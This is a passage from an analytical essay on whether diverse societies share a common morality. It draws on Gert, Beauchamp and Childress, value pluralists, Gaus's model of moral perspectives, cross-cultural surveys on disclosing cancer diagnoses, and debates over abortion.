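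Gert's appeal to what rational and impartial people accept has a similar problem. He wrote that everyone knows a doctor may not deceive patients into a useless experiment just to satisfy his own curiosity. Arras answers with the case of Chester Southam. In 1963, Southam and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly, debilitated patients in New York to test a hypothesis in immunology. The medical profession supported him, and leading journalists ridiculed his critics. Arras expects Gert to reply that doctors then had the same rules but a different view of which facts were relevant. But Gert includes the list of relevant facts in morality itself, and the patient's wishes are on that list, so doctors who ignored those wishes were not using his system.

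Slavery is a harder case for Gert, who says everyone agrees that the rules protect all moral agents impartially. Slaveholders treated enslaved people as responsible for their actions by punishing them for disobedience, but did not give them equal protection. Gert could say that the slaveholders were not impartial. That is a good reason to condemn them, but he would also be conceding that their society did not share the morality he describes.

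### Whether the norms are Western

Bach's own objection draws on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who describes two ways of telling the history of the modern West. In one, any society that gives up superstition will arrive at roughly the modern Western outlook. In the other, which Taylor prefers, that outlook belongs to a particular culture and its history, much of it Christian. The outlook includes the beliefs that individuals choose their own commitments and that human welfare is the main purpose of morality. Bach argues that Beauchamp and Childress mistake this outlook for common sense, and that their theory persuades Western readers because they share the outlook. She notes that anthropologists have found communities with no word for morality or conscience.

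Beauchamp and Childress attribute such differences to particular moralities. A better reply is that the origin of an idea does not determine how many people accept it. People with no word for morality can still blame a neighbour who steals, just as people with no word for grammar can still speak grammatically. Even Bach finds it hard to imagine a society that does not accept "do not kill".

Her objection is stronger when applied to autonomy. Beauchamp and Childress claim that respect for people's autonomous choices is as fundamental to common morality as any other principle. In Schwartz and Bardi's surveys, the black African samples ranked conformity above self-direction. This does not refute the claim, because a person can care little about independence and still think it wrong to override other people's choices. But it makes the claim much less certain than the claim that killing needs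 a justification.

### Whether the content shrinks

When someone finds a society that rejects a supposedly universal norm, Beauchamp and Childress can say that the norm belonged to a particular morality all along. Each time they do this, the common morality loses content. They used to hold that its norms were the same in every period, but by the eighth edition, in 2019, they allowed that the common morality can change. Bach imagines that changed conditions lead one society to abandon a norm that another society still needs. The norm is then no longer universal, so it loses its special authority in the second society because of events in the first.

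Beauchamp and Childress answer that the common morality is thin but not empty, and that it is hard to find a central norm that people have abandoned for a good moral reason. The main change they acknowledge is that the norms now apply to more people, including women and those who were once enslaved. Bach asks why she, as a woman, should accept the authority of a morality that only recently included her. One answer is that the norm against harm always protected women and that people failed to apply it. But that would make the norm more than what morally committed people accepted at the time, whereas the theory defines it as what such people accept.

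Some critics object more to how little the remaining norms can do than to the shrinking. Bach reports that Kukla finds them too vague to be useful in practice, while Rhodes argues that particular moralities contain norms that nobody could derive from common morality. Specification partly answers Kukla's objection, but it allows the contradictory results that Arras describes. Gert's treatment of professional duties suggests an answer to Rhodes. A geologist must act if her company pollutes a water supply, while a clerk there usually has no such duty. The geologist's duty comes from her profession, but common morality still limits what a job can require, so a getaway driver has no duty to help bank robbers escape, even if they have paid him.

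### Whether agreement gives a norm authority

Bach also cites Brand-Ballard and Trotter, who accuse such theories of turning what people believe into what they ought to do. But neither theory depends on agreement alone. According to Arras, Beauchamp and Childress justify the universal norms by their success in serving the purposes of morality, such as reducing misery and preventing early death. Gert asks what system rational people would choose for everyone if they wanted agreement and used only beliefs that all rational people share. Stratton-Lake explains that Gert calls this restriction "the blindfold of justice" because it excludes religious, nationalistic and scientific beliefs. Gert argues that such people would want rules against harming one another but would not require everyone to help whenever they could, because then nobody would be free to pursue their own projects.

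These replies answer the objection, but they make agreement less important. If the norms bind people because they reduce misery, they also bind a society that rejects them. A devout person may also ask why she should set aside the beliefs she thinks matter most. Gert answers that everyone is subject to moral judgment, so nobody should need to know about a particular historical event, such as a revelation, to understand morality. This gives her a good reason not to blame a stranger who has never read her scripture, but a weaker reason to ignore scripture when she decides what members of her own congregation owe one another.

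### How much people may disagree

On Gert's account, informed, impartial and rational people can disagree about abortion, eating animals, assisted suicide, speed limits and white lies, but they must agree that killing, hurting or deceiving a moral agent needs a justification, and that what justifies it for one person justifies it for anyone in the same circumstances. Beauchamp and Childress allow more disagreement. Two groups may specify the same norm in contradictory ways and balance it differently against other norms, as long as each accepts all the universal norms and keeps its judgments coherent. Adams allows any disagreement about what makes actions wrong and sets no exact minimum of shared rules, though he doubts that a way of life without most of the familiar general principles would count as a morality.

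All three therefore allow for the two sisters' disagreement about whether to burn or bury their father. Cremation would break Gert's rules only by breaking a promise or a law or by distressing the elder sister, and burial would distress the younger one just as much. Gert would probably treat the rest of their dispute as religious rather than moral, although each sister blames the other. Beauchamp and Childress could say that the sisters have different particular moralities. On either account, the sisters can share all of common morality and still disagree about what they must do with the body.

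## From values to a morality

Suppose a hospital in a diverse city appoints two committees. One must find values that patients and staff of every background accept. The other must find out whether they also agree on the moral rules about what information a doctor may withhold from a patient.

The values committee can do most of its work with a questionnaire. If nearly everyone rates honesty, kindness and family loyalty as important, those are common values, even if people rank them differently. The rules committee has to learn, for example, whether nurses, relatives and patients would all blame a doctor who conceals a diagnosis, and whether they would all accept the same excuses. It has found a common morality only if their answers fit one system of rules.

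Common values determine which complaints a doctor has to answer. If a patient accuses her of dishonesty, for example, she can't reply that honesty doesn't matter. A common morality would also determine whether the complaint is justified. Because Gert's system leaves some rankings of harms open, a common morality might not always give one right answer, but it would at least determine whether the doctor deserves blame.

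*Common and Personal Values in Moral Education* (1998) distinguishes common from personal values by their level of moral evaluation. It finds a related confusion in official advice on moral education, which distinguishes them by how many people hold them. For example, every household on a street could have quiet after ten as a personal ideal without it becoming a rule.

Bioethicists often want a common morality, not only common values, because they could use it to judge practices and make public policy. *Zones of Consensus and Zones of Conflict* (2003) reports that many of them assume a universal morality, the same in every period, can serve as a baseline for this work, and it recommends scepticism about that assumption. A list of common values would be a poor substitute for such a baseline, because two hospitals could honour every value on it and still have opposite policies on telling patients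 the truth.

### What agreement on values leaves open

CancerNetwork describes a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother of two small children who has pancreatic cancer that has spread extensively to her liver. Chemotherapy is unlikely to help her much. Her family know the diagnosis and ask the oncologist not to tell her how serious it is. They explain that in their culture, doctors should give any information to her husband, who will decide with his rabbi what is best for her to know. But when her family are out of the room, she has repeatedly said to a junior doctor that she wants to be told.

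Suppose the woman, her husband and the oncologist all value honesty, kindness and loyalty. To reach a shared rule about telling her, they would also have to agree on how to interpret and rank these values, whom the values cover and when to make exceptions.

The husband and the oncologist could disagree about what honesty is. The husband may think it forbids lies but permits silence. In *Exploration of clinical ethics consultation in Uganda*, a study at the Uganda Cancer Institute, one caregiver described speaking English to the doctor because the patient did not understand it. The caregiver was afraid the patient would lose hope and wanted him to have his treatment in peace. Some people would say this caregiver deceived nobody, and others would say the caregiver deceived the patient to his face. Kindness is just as open to interpretation. The husband may want to spare his wife weeks of fear,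 while the oncologist may want her to have time to say goodbye to her children.

Even if they agree about what the values mean, they may rank them differently. Li (2008), in *Cultural Configurations of Values*, argues that cultures have similar basic values but differ in how they rank them and in how much more weight they give one than another. Li's example of weight is a Confucian who puts his duty to his parents above his duty to his job. He should still go to an important meeting if his parents want to see a film, but he may miss it to take them to hospital. Similarly, the husband and the oncologist could both rank honesty above comfort and still disagree about whether a small concealment is worth a great deal of comfort.

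People who share a value can also disagree about its scope. The husband may believe that a doctor owes the truth to the family as a whole, and so has been honest once he has told the husband, while the oncologist may believe that he owes it to the patient. Finally, a rule against deceiving patients needs exceptions. Gert allows one for a serious risk of suicide, but the husband may want one for any news that would make his wife despair.

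If they agreed on all these points, they would probably reach the same verdict. They would share a moral rule if they also held one another to it. But their shared values would explain only a small part of their agreement. People who start from the same premise can reach opposite conclusions if they add different premises.

### Who should hear the diagnosis

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, asked 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles County about a similar case. They recruited 200 from each of four ethnic groups, at 31 senior citizen centres in areas with comparable incomes. Interviewers from the same ethnic group as the respondent described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread to several parts of the body. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient, whether the doctor should tell the family, and who should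 decide about putting the patient on life-prolonging machines.

| Share of respondents who thought that | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| the doctor should tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| the patient should make the decision about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

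At least 90% of every group thought that the doctor should tell the family. The groups mainly disagreed about whether the doctor should also tell the patient. Most Korean Americans (57%) wanted the family to decide about life support. Ethnicity predicted people's answers better than education, income, religion or experience of illness did.

Opinions varied widely within the groups. Nearly half of the Korean Americans wanted the doctor to tell the patient about the cancer, and almost a third of the European Americans did not want him to tell the patient that death was likely. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely than other Mexican Americans to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83% against 60%), but they were no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support. People can evidently adopt one rule from a neighbouring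 culture without the rule that usually goes with it.

Blackhall and colleagues used quotas rather than a random sample and interviewed only volunteers in one urban area, so their survey is limited evidence about elderly Americans. More importantly, they did not ask respondents how much they cared about honesty or kindness, so the survey does not show directly that people with the same values gave different answers.

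The history of American medicine makes that interpretation more plausible. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Doctors probably valued both honesty and kindness in both years, but changed their minds about what these values required.

Some of the disagreement may be about consequences. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* reports a comparison of oncologists in Japan and the United States. About 16% of the Japanese doctors and 7% of the Americans would leave it to the family to disclose the illness. The gap was much wider on stigma, with 63% of the Japanese doctors but only 7% of the Americans fearing that the patient would be stigmatized and isolated if the community found out. Doctors who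 expect the truth to isolate a patient can value honesty as much as doctors who don't expect that.

Blackhall and colleagues say they did not mean to show that Korean Americans and European Americans should have different moral rules. They recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to know about their illness and make decisions about it, or would rather leave this to their families. This seems a sensible policy, and it would allow the oncologist to answer the woman with pancreatic cancer. But it isn't neutral between the rules in dispute, because it gives the final say to the patient, while her family's rule gives it to her husband and his rabbi. A family who think that bad news destroys hope may also object to the question, since a patient can easily guess why a doctor is asking it.

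Doctors still face such requests, which physicians in *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress* reported more often than any other source of moral conflict. *Cultural context in medical ethics* argues that concealing a diagnosis may be ethical in Japan, where doctors did so without question until the 1980s. It also argues that the harmful experiments Japanese doctors performed on people without their consent during the Second World War were wrong in any context. One can accept both judgments without believing that one rule fits a whole country, because people who share a culture can want different things, as the woman with pancreatic cancer does when she wants to know her diagnosis and her family wants it concealed.

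### How differently people understand the same value

Disagreements about what a value means may be less common than the hospital cases suggest. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe typical situations in which particular values mattered. Each person wrote about four of 23 values. Some answers reflected local conditions. Indians mentioned caste when they wrote about equality, and Brazilians mentioned electric fences when they wrote about family security.

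Large differences between countries were rare, however. Only two examples differed in frequency by more than 50 percentage points. Putting rubbish in a bin was an example of protecting the environment for 62% of Brazilians but 3% of Indians, and art was an example of creativity for 57% of Britons but 6% of Indians. People in the same country gave such varied answers that differences between countries were hard to detect, especially with only about 30 people writing about each value in each country. Many of the Indian answers, which the students wrote in English, were also difficult to interpret.

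In a further study, 677 students in Brazil and Britain saw short descriptions of behaviour and chose which of six values each one promoted. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 descriptions to the intended value, and the British matched 110 of 137. British students recognised saving water as a way to protect the environment, though few had thought of it themselves. In one of a few striking exceptions, 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline for "Living your own life and not following the crowd", while 83% of the British chose freedom.

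Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in different countries care about the same values to a similar extent and think of similar examples of them. This is good evidence that students in different countries can understand one another when they talk about values. But the research tested how students interpret values, not how they rank them or what exceptions they allow. A student who knows that saving water protects the environment has not said that anyone must save water, or whether a farmer may use more of it than a golf club.

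Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the scope of a value made a difference. People in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but were less supportive of equality between men and women. In most of the other European countries, people who cared more about equality also tended to care more about gender equality, while in Turkey they tended to care slightly less about it.

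### From several values to several moralities

When people with the same values arrive at different moralities, some of them may simply be mistaken. Value pluralists often think that nobody need be. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are several basic values, and they can conflict.
2. Some of these values are incommensurable.
3. No single ranking of them is therefore correct in all cases.
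4. A morality has to rank them in some way, because people need to know what to do when they conflict.
5. Several moralities with different rankings are therefore equally reasonable.

Crowder (2006) similarly argues in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism* that a wide range of genuine goods implies a wide range of reasonable rankings. Li also holds that more than one arrangement of the same values can be justified, sometimes within one society. Crowder admits that ordinary experience of conflict does not prove pluralism, since there might be an undiscovered underlying order. This possibility seems unconvincing to him after so many centuries of searching, and the failed search gives reason to doubt monism without refuting it.

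W. D. Ross would object to the final step, although he was a pluralist himself. He thought there is a fact about what a person ought to do in each case, and that she has to find it by judgment. For example, she should break a promise to meet a friend if she needs to help the victim of a road accident, but not if she has merely found a slightly more useful way to spend the afternoon. On this view, the husband and the oncologist cannot both be right about whether to tell this woman, even though neither can prove his answer from a general ranking.

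Ross also thought that such judgments are never certain, which shows an ambiguity in "equally reasonable". Two radiologists may study the same scan with equal care and reach different diagnoses. Both are reasonable, but at least one is wrong. Ross can accept that several moralities are equally reasonable in this sense and still deny that they are equally correct.

Crowder agrees that judgment can settle many conflicts between incommensurable values. Neither liberty nor equality always comes first, but there may be a decisive reason to restrict liberty so that everyone has the material minimum they need. He adds that such reasons often come from the background commitments of a person or a society. If so, the correct answer may vary from one society to another, and the pluralist can accept several correct moralities after all. Appealing to background commitments is less helpful when the disagreement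 is within one hospital, because the husband and the oncologist bring different commitments to the same patient's case.

Ruth Chang's idea of parity gives the pluralist some support. If two moralities are on a par, people could reasonably live by either. Chang thinks that someone who faces options on a par can gain a new reason to choose one by committing to it. But options can differ in kind without being on a par. Chang points out that Mozart is more creative than a very bad sculptor, even though music is as different from the bad sculptor's work as it is from Michelangelo's. Similarly, telling every patient the truth might be on a par with letting families handle bad news for patients who prefer that, while deceiving a patient who keeps asking might be worse than either.

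Commitment is also harder for an institution than for a person. Raz's lawyer might have been a clarinettist, but her choice of career binds mainly her, whereas a hospital that commits to one rule imposes it on patients who would have chosen the other.

Ronald Dworkin rejected the first step of the argument. He believed that values, correctly understood, support one another and do not conflict. In one of his examples, a colleague asks for comments on a bad manuscript. Honesty seems to require criticism and kindness seems to forbid it, but Dworkin thought that more reflection on what each value requires might remove the conflict. Perhaps it isn't kind to let someone publish a bad book, or to let a mother die without knowing that she should say goodbye.

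Dworkin treated liberty in the same way, as a right with limits and not as permission to do whatever one likes. Li objects that liberty needs limits because it conflicts with other values. This objection is not enough by itself, because Dworkin could reply that the limits follow from what makes liberty valuable. People lose nothing worth having when the law stops them from killing their critics. But the strategy is less convincing when the loss is real. Li cites Bernard Williams's point that there can be "a cost in liberty" when a society restricts it for the sake of equality or justice. Telling people who lose liberty in this way that they had misunderstood it is unlikely to console them.

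A diverse society would not automatically have a common morality even if Dworkin was right that there is one correct way to fit honesty and kindness together. The husband and the oncologist could still disagree about what that way is.

### From pluralism to liberalism

Berlin thought that pluralism supports liberalism, which protects people's freedom to choose how to live. Crowder accepts this conclusion but criticises Berlin's arguments for it. Berlin argued that because people have to choose between conflicting values, they should value the freedom to choose. Crowder replies that these choices can be painful, and that a person might sensibly give up some freedom to avoid them. Berlin also argued that pluralism rules out a perfect society. Crowder thinks that this counts against Marxism and anarchism but not against conservatism, since conservatives do not believe in perfect societies either.

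Crowder offers three arguments of his own. First, if there are many genuine values, a society that pursues only a few neglects the others. He quotes Williams: "More, to this extent, must mean better." Second, since people can reasonably rank values in different ways, a political order should leave room for their disagreement. Third, because no rule or tradition can settle every conflict, people have to judge for themselves, so they need personal autonomy and a society that encourages it.

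The obvious objection is that this makes autonomy or diversity the supreme value that pluralists say does not exist. Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, calls the general difficulty the "priority problem". Every political order puts some values ahead of others, and incommensurability seems to remove the justification for doing so. He observes that Berlin, Crowder and William Galston all claim to derive liberalism from pluralism but arrive at different kinds of it, while John Gray thinks pluralism undermines liberalism. If pluralism had one political implication, its supporters would probably agree more on what it was.

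Bourke tries to avoid the problem by using claims about knowledge and fair procedure to derive basic constitutional rights and a democracy that makes room for public deliberation. This probably does not avoid the problem completely, since a constitutional right also gives some values priority when they conflict with others.

Crowder concedes that liberalism is not neutral. He defends its ranking of values by arguing that it accommodates an exceptionally wide range of ways of life. But a monastery may achieve a depth of piety and obedience that would be impossible if its members followed many different paths. A pluralist can take every value seriously without wanting every community to contain as many of them as possible. Crowder's argument from autonomy also supports less than he needs. A woman could think carefully about how to make hard decisions and conclude that her rabbi makes them better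 than she does. If that counts as autonomy, then autonomy is compatible with a very traditional way of life.

Galston, an American political theorist, wants a liberalism that does not depend on autonomy, because many minority groups reject autonomy as part of a good life. He would base liberalism on toleration and allow groups to keep traditional roles for women and a fundamentalist education for children, as long as their members have a right to leave. Crowder answers that people are not really free to leave unless they can judge their group's norms independently, so Galston needs autonomy too. Crowder's argument is a good reason to make sure people know about other ways of life, but a person can know enough to leave without having learned to question everything. Galston's right to leave also puts individual liberty ahead of the group's authority, so his view has the priority problem too.

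A right to leave is of little use to a woman who is too ill to leave. If the oncologist answers her questions, he puts her wish to know ahead of her family's way of making decisions. He may well be right to do so, but he needs a reason beyond pluralism.

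## Value diversity beyond the list of values

The husband and the oncologist of the woman with pancreatic cancer might also differ in ways that a list of their values would not show. The husband may classify her illness as something that happens to a family, and the oncologist may classify it as something that happens to a patient. The husband may also think that telling her will shorten her life, while the oncologist thinks it will improve the weeks she has left.

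People can differ in which values they hold (content) and in how they hold and apply them (form). Differences of form include differences in how people classify things and what consequences they expect.

### Six elements of a moral perspective

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, uses the term "moral perspective" for the whole apparatus by which a person reaches moral judgments. He models it as six elements. Suppose two city councillors have to vote on opening a supervised room where people can inject illegal drugs. Each councillor's perspective would include:

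1. Standards, meaning the values and principles she judges by. Both councillors value compassion and public safety.
2. A method for arriving at standards and revising them. One councillor asks what her church teaches, while the other looks for principles that fit his judgments about particular cases.
3. Categories, which pick out the morally relevant features of the world. One sees people who inject heroin as patients, and the other sees them as offenders.
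4. A set of options. One compares opening the room with doing nothing, while the other also considers a methadone clinic.
5. Predictive models, which estimate what society would be like under each option. One expects fewer fatal overdoses, and the other expects more dealing in nearby streets.
6. A function that applies the standards to the predicted outcomes and ranks at least some of them. It may be no more than a hunch. One councillor prefers whatever is best for the worst-off, while the other adds up the benefits to everyone.

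The councillors could have the same standards but vote differently because their categories, options, predictions or ways of ranking outcomes differ. Different methods of revising standards would not make them disagree today, but might in ten years, after her church has changed its teaching. Gaus complains that philosophers have usually looked for the source of moral disagreement only in standards.

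Gaus argues that predictions matter even to people who don't judge actions by their consequences, which some philosophers would deny. He uses John Rawls's reading of Kant, who is supposed to be one of those people. On that reading, a person tests a maxim by imagining the society that would result if everyone always acted on it, and then asking whether she could will such a society. She can't do this without predicting what the society would be like. Gert's test also requires a prediction of what would happen if everyone knew that a kind of violation was allowed.

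Gaus thinks these differences can also be useful. He cites a theorem from the social scientist Scott Page about people who predict the same quantity. Suppose the injection room would prevent 14 deaths, and two councillors predict 10 and 20. Their squared errors are 16 and 36, an average of 26. The average of their predictions is 15, with a squared error of 1. The difference, 25, equals the spread of their predictions, measured as their average squared distance from 15. By the theorem, this equality always holds, so whenever predictors disagree, their average prediction has a smaller squared error than they have on average. It may still be less accurate than the best individual prediction. The theorem also applies only if the councillors want to predict the same thing, and a councillor who cares about overdoses may have no opinion about dealing.

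### A million perspectives

Gaus supposes that there are ten reasonable positions on each of the six elements, and that every combination of reasonable positions is itself reasonable. This gives 1,000,000 reasonable perspectives. If everyone has the same standards, 100,000 remain. If everyone also has the same method for revising them, there are still 10,000. He directs this calculation at followers of Rawls, who hoped that reasonable people would hold only a small family of views about justice.

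The number ten is just an illustration. The assumption that the elements vary independently matters more, and Gaus gives a reason to doubt it. He observes that someone who thinks of an economic problem as exchange will tend to use economists' models, while someone who thinks of it as domination will tend to use sociologists'. Categories probably also affect options, since a councillor who sees drug users as offenders may never think of a methadone clinic. If categories completely determined both options and predictive models, the 100,000 perspectives with shared standards would shrink to 1,000, or to 100 if people also shared a method, which is still a large family.

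The philosopher Robert Fogelin gave another reason for doubt. In *Deep Conceptual Moral Disagreements*, Sutrop reports that Fogelin thought people who argue about abortion disagree about a whole system of mutually supporting propositions, along with styles of acting and thinking. People also learn such systems whole from families, churches and political parties. If so, many of the combinations that Gaus counts may have no adherents.

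Many perspectives can also lead to only a few verdicts. The council can only approve or reject the room, so 100,000 perspectives would support just two results. Nearly all of them would agree on some judgments, for example that a councillor may not poison her opponents. Gaus accepts that people with very different perspectives might still agree on basic rules. His calculation shows that people with the same standards can reach different judgments, but it does not estimate how often they do.

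### What people disagree about when they disagree about abortion

Gaus thinks the dispute over abortion is mainly about categories. Many opponents of abortion believe that an embryo has a soul, and they connect having a soul with having a person's rights. Many supporters of abortion rights don't have the category of a soul, and they think of a person in naturalistic terms that an embryo does not meet. He claims that the dispute would be intractable even if both sides had the same standards, since "do not kill a person" forbids abortion only if the embryo is a person.

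The anthropologist Les Beldo reaches a similar conclusion in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Why We Disagree on Matters of Conscience* and calls the disagreement mostly one of classification. He contrasts it with a dispute he studied over whaling in the Pacific Northwest. A Native American whaler and an anti-whaling activist both believed that gray whales are intelligent, feel pain and form relationships, but they disagreed about whether people may hunt them. Beldo allows that the two may have had different beliefs about death, but they may also simply have had different principles. As this case illustrates, differences of form do not explain every moral disagreement.

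Ronald Dworkin gave a different account of abortion in *Life's Dominion* (1993), where he distinguished two objections to it, which he called derivative and detached. The derivative objection is that abortion violates a fetus's right to life, which it has because it is a person. The detached objection is that abortion insults the intrinsic value of human life, whether or not the fetus has any rights. A person might object to the destruction of a great painting in the same detached way. Dworkin thought that nearly everyone who opposes abortion does so on the detached ground, even if they say otherwise.

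He also thought that most supporters of abortion rights believe in the sanctity of life, because they regard abortion as a serious decision and something to regret. The two sides interpret this shared value differently. Human life is valuable partly as a product of nature or God and partly because of what people put into it, such as education, plans and relationships. Opponents of abortion give more weight to natural creation, so they think the death of a fetus is the worst waste of life. Supporters give more weight to human investment. They may think the waste is greater when an unwanted pregnancy ruins a twenty-year-old woman's plans than when a fetus dies before anyone has invested much in it.

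The choice between these readings has practical consequences. Dworkin argued that interpretations of the sanctity of life are essentially religious, so a state that tolerates different religions should let each woman follow her own interpretation. This argument will not persuade someone who believes that a fetus is a person, because religious toleration does not include permission to kill people.

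Dworkin's main evidence was that opponents of abortion accept exceptions. The New Republic's *A Womb with a View* summarises his argument that almost everyone would permit abortion after rape or to save the mother's life, and that many people who say abortion is like murder also say the mother should decide. If a fetus has a right to life, it seems strange that its father's crime should remove that right. The detached objection explains the exception for rape more easily, since forcing a woman to bear a rapist's child also damages a human life.

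Greasley offers other explanations in *Prenatal Personhood and Life's Intrinsic Value*. People may hold inconsistent views because they have not thought about them much, and campaigners may accept exceptions only to win over moderates. Some opponents may also believe that a fetus is a person but doubt that a woman must always keep it alive. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined kidnappers connecting a woman to a violinist who will die unless he uses her body for nine months. The violinist is a person, but Thomson thought it permissible for the woman to disconnect him. This case resembles pregnancy after rape more than other pregnancies, so someone persuaded by it could accept an exception for rape without giving up the derivative objection.

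Greasley also points to the "personhood" movement in the United States. In 2011, legislators in 14 states introduced 26 measures on the legal personhood of the unborn. Such laws would probably prohibit fertility treatments in which embryos are lost, but this did not deter their supporters. Dworkin had dismissed talk of murder as a way of expressing strong feelings, but support for a law with such serious consequences is harder to dismiss. Greasley adds in the published article (2017) that voters rejected personhood measures in states including Colorado, Mississippi and North Dakota. The derivative objection may therefore describe committed campaigners better than it describes the larger number of people who dislike abortion.

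Greasley suggested that if the exceptions for rape were strategic, opponents of abortion would drop them when it became politically possible. The US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and several states then banned abortion with no exception for rape. This supports her explanation that the exceptions were strategic, at least for the legislators who wrote the bans.

Better evidence would come from cases where the two readings predict different answers. People who stop believing in souls but keep their other values should often change their minds about abortion if Gaus is right. If Dworkin is right, many of them should still oppose it, and their opposition should be gradually stronger for abortions later in pregnancy, as the natural and parental investment in the fetus increases. Researchers could also ask people in private, where they have nothing to gain from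 a compromise, whether the law should punish a woman who has an abortion as a murderer.

*Abortion, value and the sanctity of life* (1997) argues that both sides of the abortion debate believe in the intrinsic value of life only in a very weak sense, and that they would stop agreeing if anyone spelled it out more fully. Dworkin could accept much of this, because he thought the two sides disagreed about how to interpret the value. On either view, knowing that they share the value is not very informative.

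### Whether these are only disputes about facts or values

A critic may say that none of this is new, because when people with the same standards disagree, either they disagree about facts, which science can eventually settle, or they do not really have the same standards. Gert, who thought most moral disagreements were about facts, would probably have called the disagreement about the injection room factual. The critic could say that the two sides of the abortion debate have different standards, because one gives rights to a cluster of cells and the other does not.

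Gaus calls the view behind this criticism "Naïve Naturalism". On this view, the world consists of all the facts, and science represents them more and more accurately. People who reason well, accept the best current science and have the same standards will therefore reach the same moral judgments.

Gaus replies that describing the world requires classifying things, which means attending to some differences and ignoring others. For example, one person might group an embryo with a tumour as clusters of cells, and a newborn baby with an adult as persons. Another might group the embryo, the baby and the adult as beings with souls, and leave the tumour by itself. The two could disagree about whether the embryo is like the tumour while agreeing on the biology.

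Gaus adds that scientists also depend on categories. Early researchers thought of electricity as a liquid, so they tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Many seventeenth-century physicists believed that the shape, size and motion of tiny particles could explain everything in nature. Their scheme had no place for a force such as gravity. When scientists replace one scheme with another, he argues, they may solve more problems but lose some useful distinctions.

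These examples show that evidence does not come already sorted into categories, but they also support the critic. Physicists came to accept gravity, and nobody now thinks electricity is a liquid. Scientists can reject a set of categories when another explains more, so people might settle some moral disputes about categories the same way. For example, people once explained epilepsy as demonic possession, which few doctors would now accept as a reasonable alternative.

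Personhood is different, because no discovery about embryos seems likely to settle it. Greasley imagines scientists finding that a fetus has memories and simple desires. Some people would still deny that it is a person until it can breathe independently. If scientists instead found that it has no consciousness before birth, others would still say it is a person because it is human. She concludes that the dispute is fundamentally moral. Her conclusion is a good answer to Naïve Naturalism, but it also weakens Gaus's distinction between categories and standards, since a decision to call something a person is partly a decision about how to treat it. His distinction works better for souls. A believer usually thinks the soul exists regardless of what anyone values, and concludes that a familiar rule therefore protects the embryo.

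The critic can therefore redescribe many differences of form as differences in values, but then there would be fewer common values than surveys suggest. If two people who both rate human life as supremely important have different values whenever they classify embryos differently, then their high ratings are poor evidence that they share a value. If the critic keeps the ordinary, looser meaning of "value", the two people do share one, but it does not lead them to the same rule.

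### Intentions, taboos and moral facts

Most of the examples so far come from philosophers, but researchers have also tested several differences of form directly. The first is how much people care whether someone meant to do harm.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. The others were Los Angeles and a rural Western community, Storozhnitsa. Each person heard short stories in which a man hit someone, stole a bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated, on five-point scales, how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and how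 it would affect his reputation.

Across all ten societies, intention or motive made the odds of a judgment one point more severe about five times as high. The odds were 20 times as high for theft, seven times for poisoning, and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. Intention had the largest effect in the two Western communities. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where some people consider it improper to speculate about other people's reasons.

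Barrett and colleagues also told stories in which a man who hit someone had an excuse. People in every society were more lenient if he acted in self-defence or needed to get past someone to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. A sincere belief that it was good to hit weak people to toughen them up was not an excuse in any of the societies. This last result suggests that people in a diverse society who disagree about a rule will blame one another even when they know that the disagreement is sincere.

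The people of Yasawa and Los Angeles agreed that poisoning a well is bad but disagreed about whom to blame for it, which a moral rule has to settle. A Gertian would say they disagreed about when a violation is excusable, although Gert listed intention among the facts that everyone has to consider.

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Barrett, who led the study, and Saxe warn against dividing the world into cultures that care about intentions and cultures that don't. Americans also ignore intentions in some cases, such as speeding. People who depend on scarce water may think that putting anything in a shared well is reckless, and so blame a man who didn't know he was adding poison. If that is the explanation, the people in the study may all have accepted a rule against carelessness and applied it to different conditions. That would support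 the critic who thinks such disagreements are about facts.

Barrett and Saxe argue that the role of intention varies much more between contexts than between societies. The original figures do not clearly support "much more", because the effect of intention varied about equally between societies and between types of offence (variance estimates of 0.26 and 0.25). But their explanation fits research from Madagascar. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that many people there expect incest to cause failed crops and the deaths of children, even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community then has to help repair the damage. The same people carefully distinguish a neighbour who breaks a bucket by accident from one who does it on purpose. They seem to have a familiar view of blame but an unfamiliar view of what incest causes, which in Gaus's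 model is a difference in predictive models.

People also differ in whether they will trade one value for another. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call a value sacred if a community treats it as so important that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods such as money. They recruited 127 American students from political groups and asked them about 14 kinds of transaction. Five were routine, such as paying a cleaner, and nine involved things that people could not legally buy, such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine transactions and 4.48 for the illegal ones. The illegal transactions outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists, but libertarians hardly minded them. The sample included only 12 libertarians, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but one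 would expect such a difference if libertarians think that adults may sell whatever they own.

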